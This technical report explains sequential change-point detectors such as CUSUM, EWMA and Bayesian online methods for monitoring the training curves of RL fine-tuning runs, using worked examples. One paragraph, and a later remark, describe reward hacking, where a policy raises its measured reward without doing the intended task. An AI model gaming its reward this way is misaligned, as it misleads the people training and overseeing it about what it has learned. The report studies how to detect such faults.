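# Sequential change-point detection on the training curves of large models

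## What a fine-tuning run records and what it means to detect a change

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics that deals with streams of numbers whose behaviour may change at an unknown time. A detector reads the stream one value at a time and raises an alarm when the new values stop looking like the old ones. Factories were early users of these methods for quality control. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists power networks, epidemics and seismology among the later applications.

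Training a large language model produces streams of the same kind. At every step, the training software writes several numbers to a log, known as training telemetry, and engineers watch the curves for signs of trouble. Mistakes cost money, whether a late alarm lets a failing run continue or a false alarm leads engineers to stop a run that was going well. Even the demonstration run in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page of a training tool, occupies eight processors for about a day to train a model with only half a billion parameters.

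Three families of methods could automate the monitoring of training curves. CUSUM adds up small deviations until the total passes a threshold. Bayesian online change-point detection keeps a running probability that a change has just happened. Rolling-window drift tests compare the latest stretch of a curve with an earlier one. How well any of them works depends first on what the curves measure.

### The training loop

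Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning improves a model that can already write text through trial and reward. The model being trained is called the policy because it is treated mathematically as a rule for choosing the next token (a word or a piece of one).

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed runs, describes one step of the training loop. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. The policy writes several answers to each, and the software stores the probability the policy gave to each token it chose. A reward function then scores the answers. This is often a program that checks the final result, called a verifiable reward, and otherwise a second network trained to predict human preferences. The trainer adjusts the policy to make the tokens of good answers more probable and those of bad answers less probable, logs the step's averages,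 and starts again. Because the changed policy writes the next batch of answers, the numbers logged at step 200 come from a different model than those logged at step 100, even in a run without faults.

Two algorithms dominate the literature on these curves. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. The difference between the actual reward and the critic's prediction is called the advantage, and it sets the direction and size of the change to each token's probability. PPO limits this change by dividing the token's new probability by the stored one and ignoring any further gain in the objective once this ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

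Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the band and drops the critic. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers then get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, a 2026 paper, gives the expected variance of rewards within a group as p(1−p)(g−1)/g, where p is the chance of a right answer and g is the group size. For groups of eight, this variance falls from 0.22 at p = 0.5 to 0.04 at p = 0.95, so the signal weakens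 as the policy gets close to answering every question correctly.

### Four curves

**Reward**, the simplest of the four, is the average score of all answers in the batch. It is noisy even when the policy doesn't change. With 32 prompts and eight answers each, the mean reward of a policy that gets half its answers right varies between batches with a standard deviation of at least 0.03.

**Entropy** measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. For one position it is −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary, and the logged value is the average over all generated tokens. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. Low entropy means the policy writes nearly the same answer every time.

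**Policy KL** measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model, usually the one it started as. The trainer estimates it by computing u − log u − 1 for each sampled token, where u is the ratio of the reference model's probability to the policy's, and averaging the results. A token whose probability the policy has raised from 0.5 to 0.8 contributes 0.095. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, on controlling such runs, instead sums log-probability differences over a whole answer, which gives far larger numbers for long answers. A ceiling such as the 0.5 that Verma suggests therefore applies in another codebase only if both average in the same way. Detection theory also uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the distributions of the logged numbers after and before a change, which this report calls the information divergence.

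A run may not record a policy KL curve. Hugging Face's tool logs the KL only when the training objective includes a penalty on it, and the penalty is off by default. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi models also dropped the penalty. An engineer can log the KL without penalising it, but this requires running the reference model over every batch.

The meaning of **loss** depends on the training method. In supervised training, it measures error on fixed data, so a falling curve is a sign of improvement. A policy-gradient loss is a formula whose gradient gives the right update direction at the current policy, and its value is incidental. *Extra Material*, part of an OpenAI course on reinforcement learning, says, "The loss function means nothing."

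In GRPO, the logged loss can stay near zero while the policy learns. When the trainer makes a single update per batch, every probability ratio equals 1 at the moment it computes the loss, so the loss is the negative of the average advantage, plus any KL penalty. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so if each answer counts equally, only the KL penalty is left, whatever the policy has learned. In a forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a respondent multiplied the final policy KL from one such log, 0.00055, by the penalty weight, 0.04, and got 0.000022, almost exactly the reported loss. Non-zero gradients showed that the weights were still changing. Some versions of GRPO average over tokens, which gives longer answers more weight. The logged loss then depends on whether the longer answers happened to score better, which doesn't measure progress either.

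Von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, argues that a GRPO loss can rise, fall or oscillate in a healthy run, and suggests watching it only for sudden jumps. That seems right, so the loss is a useful channel (one monitored curve) for detecting crashes but little else.

### How the curves move

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that became a common reference point. In its first runs with plain PPO or GRPO, entropy fell quickly and some groups of answers became nearly identical. *DAPO* attributes this to the band that limits probability ratios. A token with probability 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before the limit applied, whereas a token at 0.9 had no effective limit, so likely tokens kept gaining probability. Raising the upper edge of the band from 1.2 to 1.28 stopped the fall in entropy. After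 that, a slow rise in entropy accompanied better performance, although very high entropy often came with gibberish.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later worked out the mechanism. It shows that changing the score of a token with probability p by a small amount ε changes the entropy H by about −εp(H + log p). Rewarding the token therefore lowers entropy whenever p exceeds e^(−H). At 0.60 nats that threshold is 0.55, so rewarding a token that the policy already favoured narrows the policy further. (In a full GRPO step the threshold shifts to an average over the vocabulary, but the same reasoning applies.) Entropy clearly declined in the paper's standard GRPO runs, yet the models improved. The smaller one, with seven billion parameters, went from 32% to 48% on held-out mathematics problems. A falling entropy curve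 is thus compatible with successful training, although methods that slowed the fall did somewhat better.

Runs can also fail in the opposite direction, with entropy rising. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about four billion parameters with verifiable rewards and found that reward collapsed just as entropy rose sharply. The four collapses came at around steps 160, 200, 360 and 600. When the researchers blocked the updates they predicted would raise entropy, all four runs stayed stable. When they also blocked those they predicted would lower it, collapse came sooner. These interventions are better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between the two curves. The experiments don't show how common such collapses are, because the team chose settings that were known to collapse.

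An entropy alarm therefore has to detect both falls and rises. Verma recommends intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. This is a sensible guard against the kind of collapse in which entropy falls, but it would miss a sharp rise.

In a healthy run, reward and policy KL follow their own patterns. Lambert shows a GRPO run on the OLMo-2-7B model in which reward climbs over about a million sampled answers while policy KL rises and then fluctuates. But a climbing reward is only weak evidence that a run is going well. Yu and colleagues found that final training reward often correlated little with validation accuracy.

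### What a monitor should catch, and what it should leave alone

Loss spikes are the most obvious failure. One misconfiguration in Verma's catalogue makes the loss undefined on the first step, with gradients around a million. A simple limit catches this without any detection theory.

Collapse, a breakdown in which the policy loses diversity, coherence or reward, can take longer to show. In the narrowing form, entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, typically between steps 20 and 50. In a late form, training is stable for about 80 steps before the policy collapses. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle behind the narrowing form, in which low entropy leads to rewards without variance, the gradient vanishes, and the policy stagnates.

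Reward hacking is the hardest to see, because the policy raises the measured reward without doing the intended task. In the pattern that Verma describes, reward holds steady or climbs while policy KL rises, the text becomes repetitive, and the score from an independent judge falls. Dating the onset therefore requires a measure of quality independent of the reward.

A monitor should ignore many other changes. Reward rises because the policy is learning, and it drops when the trainer moves on to harder problems. Policy KL grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and entropy drifts. Yu and colleagues saw answer length stagnate or shrink for considerable periods without concluding that anything was wrong. Statisticians call any change over time in a channel's distribution nonstationarity, whether the change is benign or harmful.

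Even people find it difficult to tell a run that is learning from one that is dead. Verma recounts a run on a 32-billion-parameter model in which 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss, though the policy was learning steadily from the remaining steps. The problems were hard, and in many groups every attempt failed. The run looked so broken that the team wrote the order to kill it. In another of Verma's runs, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model, and that run was dead. The two logs would have looked the same for long stretches.

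### Online and retrospective detection

There are two ways to look for a change point, the step at which a channel's distribution changes. Retrospective segmentation divides the finished curve into stretches that each look uniform. It usually locates a change more accurately because it can use data from after the change. Online detection has to decide at each step using only the data so far. Xie and colleagues express this by requiring the alarm time to be a stopping time, meaning that whether the alarm sounds at step n can depend only on the first n values.

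Only an online method can detect a failure in time to save the run. Researchers use retrospective rules to decide when a failure began, then grade online alarms against that date. YSS and colleagues place collapse at step t if reward drops below half its value at t within the next 50 steps and stays there for at least ten. Nobody could apply that rule live, because it may need about 60 steps of data after t. The dates are also imprecise. For one model and dataset, they put the collapse at around step 600, but elsewhere in the paper they say the unprotected run began to collapse at roughly step 500. An alarm at step 550 would be about 50 steps early by the first date and about 50 steps late by the second.

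### Delay, lead time and average run length

The detection delay is T − ν, where T is the step of the first alarm, ν is the change point, and T ≥ ν. Some authors add one, so that an alarm at the change point counts as a delay of one step. Lead time is the number of steps by which the alarm precedes an event that people care about, such as a drop in a held-out score.

Neither number measures false alarms. The usual measure is the average run length, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when no change ever occurs. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. On training curves, one would estimate the average run length from healthy runs, where every alarm is false.

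Lowering a detector's alarm threshold shortens its delay but also its average run length. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated stream whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at sample 500. With the threshold at 2, their detector responds 60 samples after the shift. A threshold of 1 would shorten the delay but cause a false alarm at sample 112. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, notes that when a minimum average run length is required, no procedure gives the shortest expected delay for every possible change point, so theorists compare detectors by their worst-case delay.

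This invented example is a run of 500 steps that records one channel, entropy. While the run is healthy, entropy has a level of 0.60 nats, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.02. At step 300, a fault lowers the level by 0.02 nats, or one standard deviation, without changing the noise. The fault is deliberately small, because a collapse from 0.4 to 0.05 nats would be a drop of more than 17 of these standard deviations and obvious on a plot. Real curves are messier, since they drift and their neighbouring values depend on each other.

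Suppose a detector raises an alarm at step 340 and a held-out test first shows damage at step 400.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Run begins, entropy level 0.60 |
| 300 | Fault lowers the level to 0.58 |
| 340 | Detector raises its first alarm |
| 400 | Held-out test first shows damage |
| 500 | Run ends |

The delay is 40 steps and the lead time is 60. A timer that raises an alarm every 20 steps, regardless of what is in the log, would raise one at step 300, for a delay of zero and a lead time of 100. It would score better than the detector on both measures, despite having already raised fourteen false alarms. Verma claims that the usual panels warn 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks, but gives no false-alarm rate. Without that rate, we can't tell whether the panels are a good warning system or just raise alarms often.

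A slightly better detector raises an alarm whenever a single entropy value falls below a fixed threshold. For the invented run, we can calculate its performance exactly from the normal distribution.

| Alarm line (nats) | Average run length (steps) | Chance of a false alarm before step 300 | Mean delay if none (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 6 | nearly 100% | 1 |
| 0.56 | 44 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.54 | 741 | 33% | 43 |
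| 0.52 | about 31,600 | 1% | 740 |

The mean delays assume that the run continues until the detector raises an alarm. With the threshold at 0.52, the mean delay is 740 steps, but this run has only about 200 steps left after the fault, so the detector would miss the fault roughly three times in four.

With an average run length of 741 steps, this detector would raise a false alarm in about half of all healthy 500-step runs, because the time to the first alarm varies widely around its average. Holding that share to 5% takes an average run length of about 9,750 steps, and an alarm line low enough for that gives a mean delay of around 300 steps. The detector is slow because it judges each value alone. Twenty slightly low values in a row are strong evidence of a fault, but it has no way to combine them.

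## CUSUM and its guarantee on detection delay

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, can raise an alarm over a series of slightly low values even if none of them is unusual on its own. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for factory inspection. Mathematicians later proved that, under strict assumptions, no detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

### From likelihood ratios to a running total

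Suppose we know the distribution of a channel's values in a healthy run, f₀, and their distribution after a fault, f₁. Each new value x then provides a definite amount of evidence, the log-likelihood ratio:

s = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

The log-likelihood ratio s is positive when x is more probable under the fault and negative when x is more probable in a healthy run. As Xie and colleagues explain, its average is negative before the change. After the change, the average equals the information divergence, which is positive. A running total of s therefore drifts downward while the run is healthy and upward once the fault begins.

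The total's height alone tells us little, because a long healthy stretch leaves it far below zero. What matters is how far it has climbed from its lowest point so far, and one line of arithmetic keeps track of that:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + s_t)

The reset to zero discards evidence that the run used to be healthy, which has no bearing on whether it is healthy now.

*Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, works out the case of normally distributed values whose mean shifts while their spread stays the same. Let z be a value's deviation from the healthy mean, in standard deviations, and let δ be the size of the shift in the same unit. Then s = δ(z − δ/2). Dividing by the constant δ gives the usual form of CUSUM:

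S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

The slack k is how far above the mean a value must be to raise the CUSUM total, and any value below that level lowers it. The derivation sets k to half the shift. The threshold h is the amount of evidence needed for an alarm. For a shift of one standard deviation, an alarm at h = 5 means that the values since the last reset are about e⁵, or 148, times as probable under the fault as in a healthy run.

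This formula detects only rises. To detect falls as well, a monitor keeps a second total with the sign of z reversed and raises an alarm when either total passes h. Monitoring entropy requires this two-sided form, because runs can fail with entropy rising or falling. The second total also makes false alarms more frequent. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the rule that the reciprocals of the two totals' average run lengths add up to the reciprocal of the pair's, so a symmetrical pair has half the average run length of either total alone.

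### CUSUM on the example run

In the invented run, the fault at step 300 shifts entropy by one standard deviation, so k = 0.5, and h = 5 is a common default. Because the shift is downward, z is (0.60 − entropy) / 0.02. Here is one possible set of values, assuming that the total was at zero just before the fault:

| Step | Entropy | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.590 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 301 | 0.572 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
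| 302 | 0.596 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 303 | 0.566 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 304 | 0.584 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 305 | 0.558 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 306 | 0.602 | −0.6 | 3.1 |
| 307 | 0.578 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| 308 | 0.574 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 309 | 0.582 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| 310 | 0.570 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

The alarm comes at step 310, a delay of 10 steps. The lowest value, 0.558, would not have crossed a fixed alarm line at 0.54.

CUSUM also roughly dates the fault to the step after the total was last at zero. Here that is step 301, one step late. In a worked example from Bourazas, the true change comes at sample 11 and the alarm at sample 13, but the total was last at zero at sample 7, so CUSUM dates the change to sample 8.

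According to figures published by the software company SAS, a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an average run length of 931 steps. After a shift of one standard deviation, it takes an average of 10.4 values to raise an alarm, counting the first faulty one, so the mean delay is about 9.4 steps. On the same fault, the fixed line at 0.54 had a mean delay of 43 steps, more than four times as long. It also had more frequent false alarms, with an average run length of 741 steps.

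Bourazas shows that the fixed line is itself a CUSUM, with h = 0 and k equal to the line's distance from the mean. The line at 0.54 is three standard deviations from the mean, so it is tuned to a shift of six standard deviations, six times the size of this fault, which is why it does so badly here. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, finds that a three-standard-deviation line is faster than CUSUM for shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations, but by less than one step.

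### False alarms in a run of 500 steps

The two-sided version has an average run length of 465 steps. The time to the first false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy run of n steps is about

1 − e^(−n / average run length)

For 500 steps, that is 66%. An engineer who stopped the run at every alarm would stop about two healthy runs in three.

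A higher threshold solves this problem with little added detection delay. The first three average run lengths below come from SAS, and the last row comes from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas gives.

| h | Average run length, two-sided (steps) | Chance of a false alarm in a healthy 500-step run | Mean delay for a shift of one standard deviation (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
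| 4 | 168 | 95% | 7.4 |
| 5 | 465 | 66% | 9.4 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 32% | 11.4 |
| 8 | about 9,560 | 5% | about 15 |

Raising the threshold h by one unit multiplies the average run length by about 2.7 and adds two steps to the detection delay. The delay grows so little because the total rises by half a unit per step after the fault. In a healthy run the total drifts downward, so it crosses a high threshold only through an unlikely series of values, and each extra unit of h makes such a series less likely by a constant factor.

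The default of h = 5 therefore seems a poor choice for training runs of this length. Raising h from 5 to 8 adds six steps of delay and cuts the chance of a false alarm from 66% to 5%. A fixed threshold on single values had a mean delay of around 300 steps at the same 5% chance. These figures are for one channel, and a monitor that watches several needs a higher threshold on each.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

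Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, gave the first general answer to whether another detector could do better than CUSUM. Lorden's measure of delay is pessimistic. For each possible change point, it takes the least favourable sequence of earlier values and averages the delay that follows, then takes the largest of these averages over all change points. For CUSUM, the least favourable sequence is one that leaves the total at zero when the fault begins.

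Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches the smallest possible worst-case delay as the required average run length grows. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any required average run length.

The smallest possible delay has a simple approximate form:

delay ≈ log(average run length) / information divergence

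After the fault, each value adds evidence equal, on average, to the information divergence. A longer average run length requires more evidence before an alarm. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normal data, the information divergence is δ²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 nats per step. An average run length of 10,000 steps requires about ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 nats, which implies a delay of about 18 steps.

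Under this formula, doubling the average run length adds only 1.4 steps to that delay. Halving the size of the fault quarters the information divergence, which quadruples the delay to about 74 steps. If a fault leaves a channel's distribution unchanged, the information divergence is zero and no detector can find the fault in that channel. Reward hacking can leave the distribution of the reward curve almost unchanged. For such faults, the choice of which channel to monitor matters far more than the choice of detector.

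The 18 steps are an approximation whose relative error shrinks as the average run length grows. For a one-sided CUSUM with an average run length of 10,000, Siegmund's formula gives a delay of about 15 steps. Part of the difference comes from the choice of threshold. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that a threshold of log γ, in nats, guarantees an average run length of at least γ. The paper uses CUSUM to decide when a finished model has reasoned long enough about a question. For γ = 10,000, the threshold is 9.2, at which Siegmund's formula gives an average run length of about 64,000 and a delay of almost 19 steps. This threshold is higher than necessary, so an engineer with enough healthy data should measure the false-alarm rate and lower the threshold to match.

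Both proofs rest on strong assumptions. The values must be independent, with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it, and the detector's designer must know both distributions. Training curves have trends and correlated neighbouring values, which can make false alarms far too frequent even when the formula predicts a short delay.

Even without trends or correlation, no one knows a channel's healthy mean exactly. An engineer who estimates it from 16 independent values will typically be off by a quarter of a standard deviation. This error affects the detector just as a real shift of that size would. In SAS's table for k = 0.5 and h = 5, such a shift reduces the average run length from 465 steps to 139. The optimality theorem still holds for the assumed distributions, but these no longer match the run's.

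### When the fault is not the assumed size

The slack k is chosen from a guess about the size of the fault, and CUSUM is optimal only for faults of that size. The table compares three two-sided CUSUMs, taken from SAS's table and designed for shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations. Their average run lengths are similar, though somewhat longer for the CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 standard deviation.

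| Actual shift (standard deviations) | k = 0.25, h = 8 | k = 0.5, h = 5 | k = 1, h = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average run length) | 368 | 465 | 358 |
| 0.25 (mean delay) | 83 | 138 | 190 |
| 0.5 (mean delay) | 28 | 37 | 67 |
| 1 (mean delay) | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 (mean delay) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Underestimating the size of the shift delays detection of a large fault by a step or two, but overestimating it can delay detection of a small fault by a hundred steps.

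*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives a formula that explains the asymmetry. The paper studies text written by a language model rather than training curves, but the formula applies to a CUSUM built on any score. The delay is about log(average run length) divided by an information rate, which can't exceed the information divergence. For normal data, that rate is 2k(δ − k), which reaches its maximum of δ²/2 when k is half the true shift δ. The rate is still 75% of the maximum if the shift is twice as large as assumed, but it is zero if the shift is half as large as assumed, because δ then equals k.

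If the shift is smaller than k, the total keeps drifting downward after the fault, so an alarm occurs only by chance. Raising the threshold h then lengthens the delay considerably. With k = 0.5, going from h = 5 to h = 6 increases the average wait from 139 values to 249 for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, but adds only two values for a shift of a full standard deviation.

*Change Detection Algorithms* lists three ways to choose the assumed shift: the smallest that matters, the most likely, or the one with the worst consequences if missed. For training runs, the smallest shift worth stopping for seems the best choice, since underestimating the shift does little harm.

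Another option is to estimate the size of the shift from the data. For each possible starting step of the fault, the generalized likelihood ratio method, also in that chapter, finds the shift that best fits the values since then. For normal data, the evidence for a fault that began n values ago is the square of the sum of those n values of z, divided by 2n. The method raises an alarm when the largest result crosses a threshold. Because it searches over more possibilities, this threshold must be higher than CUSUM's for the same false-alarm rate. The method also has to keep past values because it has no one-line update. The extra computation was once a serious drawback, but it is trivial for a training run, which logs perhaps a few thousand steps per channel.

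An alarm doesn't prove that the mean has moved. Bourazas takes a one-sided CUSUM with an average run length of 200 steps and shows that doubling the standard deviation of the data, with the mean unchanged, cuts the average time to an alarm to about 15 steps. On a reward curve, a switch to prompts with more variable scores could have this effect, even if the policy performed no worse on average.

### Page–Hinkley and EWMA

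The Page–Hinkley test replaces the fixed healthy mean with the average of all values so far. To detect a rise, it computes

m_t = m_{t−1} + (x_t − x̄_t − d)

where x̄_t is the running average and d is the slack. It raises an alarm when m_t exceeds its own past minimum by more than a threshold λ. Apart from the moving reference, this is CUSUM in its original form, as a climb from the lowest point.

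With a running average, the engineer doesn't need to choose a baseline, but the average also moves toward the faulty level, which makes the fault harder to detect. Suppose entropy shifts by one standard deviation after 300 healthy steps. Ten steps later, the running average has moved by only about 3% of the shift, so the test works almost as well as CUSUM. If the shift comes after only 30 healthy steps, the running average has moved halfway to the new level 30 steps later. With a slack of half a standard deviation, the test's total then stops growing. Its average path peaks at about 6 standard deviations, so a threshold of 8 would miss many such faults. This is a weakness for reinforcement-learning runs, where some collapses begin between steps 20 and 50.

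Default settings can also delay detection. CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, sets the slack to 0.005 and the threshold to 50, and starts testing after 30 values. If an engineer applied these settings to the example run's entropy in nats, with the sign reversed so that the fall became a rise, the fault would add at most 0.015 per step to the CUSUM statistic, which would take more than 3,300 steps to reach 50. Dividing the channel by its standard deviation in healthy training first avoids this mismatch of scale, but the threshold would still need calibration.

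An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, smooths the channel instead of adding up deviations:

g_t = (1 − λ) g_{t−1} + λ z_t

λ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the threshold in Page–Hinkley. The detector raises an alarm when |g_t| exceeds L√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is L times the long-run standard deviation of the smoothed curve. With λ = 0.1, a value from 20 steps ago counts about 12% as much as the latest one. Setting L to 2.8 then puts the limit at 0.64 and gives an average run length of roughly 500 steps. After a shift of one standard deviation, the average path crosses the limit at the tenth value, so EWMA is about as fast as CUSUM on this fault. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* has tables for choosing λ and L together to reach a desired average run length.

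CUSUM keeps old values at full weight until it resets and then discards them, whereas EWMA discounts them at a constant rate and never resets. An EWMA can therefore be on the wrong side of zero when a fault begins, which delays detection. In the same example, if g is at −0.3 when an upward shift begins, its average path crosses the limit at the thirteenth value instead of the tenth. A two-sided CUSUM avoids this delay because neither total can fall below zero. The main practical advantage of EWMA is that many training dashboards already smooth their curves this way, so an engineer only has to add a limit.

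### Learned likelihood ratios

The formulas so far assume normal noise and a shift in the mean. If the healthy and faulty distributions have other shapes, the optimal CUSUM still adds up log-likelihood ratios, which a neural network can learn from examples. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of healthy and faulty values, its ideal output is the probability p = f₁/(f₀ + f₁) that a value is faulty, and log(p/(1 − p)) is the log-likelihood ratio. *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection* (2022) develops this idea by feeding a network's training loss into the CUSUM recursion, and analyzes the resulting average run length and delay.

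Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues, in *DeepLLR-CUSUM* (2025), applied a similar method to records of computer-network traffic. They trained a small neural network to distinguish data from before and after a change, and used its output in place of the Gaussian formula. They set the threshold so that the average run length, simulated by resampling blocks of healthy data, met the target. Resampling whole blocks preserves some of the dependence between neighbouring values, so the calibration relies less on assuming independence.

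The gain in speed was small. *DeepLLR-CUSUM* reports average delays of 1.2 to 1.3 samples, against 1.3 to 1.5 for a Gaussian CUSUM. A third detector, which summed the forecasting errors of a recurrent network, took 28 to 55 samples. The researchers had injected changes in the shape of the distribution and in the dependence between values, which should favour the learned method. But the Gaussian version already raised alarms after one or two samples, so there was little room for improvement, and the test provides little evidence about faint faults.

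Itkin found a larger difference on a harder problem, detecting the point at which a model's text begins to contain false claims. The detectors read 33 measurements per token. At an average run length of 100 tokens, a Gaussian CUSUM took about 41 tokens to detect the change. A CUSUM with a learned score took 11.5 tokens in the cases it caught, but it caught only 24% of them. Most of its advantage over a simple linear classifier came from a better score for each token, and a smaller part came from adding up the scores. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens, so even the learned score captured only a fraction of the available information.

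The Gaussian formula may lose less on a single training curve, because a logged entropy is an average over thousands of tokens, and such averages tend to have nearly normal noise over short stretches. A learned ratio helps more when a monitor combines many channels whose joint behaviour changes. But it needs examples from both before and after the change, so a team would first have to collect failed runs. A classifier trained on runs where entropy collapsed might also miss one where entropy exploded.

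## Bayesian online change-point detection

CUSUM requires the mean of the healthy curve and a guess at the size of the fault. Bayesian online change-point detection can estimate both from the curve. At every step, it computes the probability that the curve's current behaviour began one step ago, two steps ago, and so on back to the start. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents the standard version.

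### The run-length recursion

The method tracks the run length r, the number of values since the last change point. (This differs from the average run length, which measures false alarms.) At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. It can't be observed directly, so the method keeps a probability for every possible run length.

The engineer supplies a hazard H and a model of the values within a segment. The hazard is the prior probability of a change at any given step. It can depend on how long the current segment has lasted, but most users keep it constant at 1/λ, which implies that segments last λ steps on average. The model includes a prior for the level of a new segment.

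For each run length r, the model computes a predictive distribution for the next value from only the last r values. For the invented entropy curve, suppose the noise has its usual standard deviation of 0.02 nats and the prior for a new segment's level has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20. With no data from the segment, the predictive standard deviation is 0.201. It falls to 0.028 after one value and is practically 0.02 after 300.

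Write w(r) for the joint probability of run length r and all the data so far, and π(r) for the density that run length r gave to the newest value. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Read the new value and compute π(r) for every run length.
2. Growth: new w(r + 1) = w(r) · π(r) · (1 − H).
3. Reset: new w(0) = H · Σ w(r) · π(r), summed over all run lengths.
4. Normalisation: divide every new w by their total, which gives the posterior probability of each run length.
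5. Add the new value to the running sums behind each predictive distribution.

Each new value shifts probability toward the run lengths that predicted it well. After a change, a long run length still predicts the old level, so it loses a little probability at each step until a short one becomes more probable.

Each step adds one more run length to update, so the computation per step grows in proportion to the data seen. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the tail of the run-length distribution once its total probability falls below about 10⁻⁴, which keeps the average number of updates per step near the expected run length. *Non-stationary coin tosses* (2024), a tutorial, instead keeps a fixed number of the most probable run lengths. Neither method is necessary for a 500-step training run, because the full calculation takes only about 125,000 updates per channel.

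Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from a drilled well, stock returns and the dates of mining disasters. In the well data, the run length dropped where the mean visibly jumped. They didn't measure detection delay or false alarms on any of the three datasets.

### The probability at run length zero

With a constant hazard H, the probability that the run length is zero can't be used as an alarm, because it always equals H, whatever the data. The growth terms add up to (1 − H) · Σ w(r) · π(r) and the reset term is H · Σ w(r) · π(r), so after normalisation the probability at zero is exactly H. A run length of zero means that the next value will be the first of a new segment, so no value has yet provided evidence about that segment.

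Some software changes the reset step so that the newest value already belongs to the new segment. Fast-BOCPD's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, a library manual, describes this variant and reports the probability at zero as the change-point probability. This probability now changes with the data, but the evidence for a new segment comes from a single value. With the priors above and a hazard of 1/200, one value four standard deviations from the healthy mean raises the probability to 58%, while a value one standard deviation away leaves it below 0.1%. Using it to raise alarms therefore amounts to setting a fixed alarm line on single values, with the same weakness against small faults.

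An alarm has to use either the probability of a short run, such as 1 to 50 steps, or a drop in the most probable run length. Using the drop is simpler, but *Non-stationary coin tosses* warns that it can be noisy even when the model fits the data. Using the probability of a short run requires a window longer than the expected delay. By default, the code in sdt-python's *Source code for sdt.changepoint.bayes_online* reads the probability of a run of exactly three steps. Three values are rarely enough to identify a small fault, and the exact time of a change is usually uncertain, so its probability is spread over several neighbouring run lengths. Summing the probabilities over the longer window avoids both problems.

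### The example run

With a hazard of 1/200, the prior odds against a change at a given step are 199 to 1, or about 5.3 nats. If the engineer knows the new level, a shift of one standard deviation supplies 0.5 nats of evidence per value on average. After three values, the probability of a change at the right step is only about 2%, and it takes about 11 values to bring the odds to even.

If the new level is unknown, the evidence builds up more slowly, because the prior gives some probability to levels from 0.2 to 1.0, nearly all of which are wrong. With a prior spread of τ standard deviations, this reduces the evidence by ½ log(1 + nτ²) nats after n values. Here τ is 10, and the expected evidence reaches 5.3 nats only after about 17 values. A prior spread of one standard deviation would reduce that to about 13 values, but would make the model slower to detect a large fall.

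The table shows the results of both versions on the entropy values from the CUSUM example. The calculations assume that the healthy level is known and ignore possible changes before step 300.

| Step | CUSUM total | Probability of a change, new level known | Probability of a change, new level unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 303 | 1.8 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 305 | 3.7 | 40% | 4% |
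| 306 | 3.1 | 27% | 2% |
| 308 | 4.5 | 61% | 5% |
| 310 | 5.9 | 87% | 18% |

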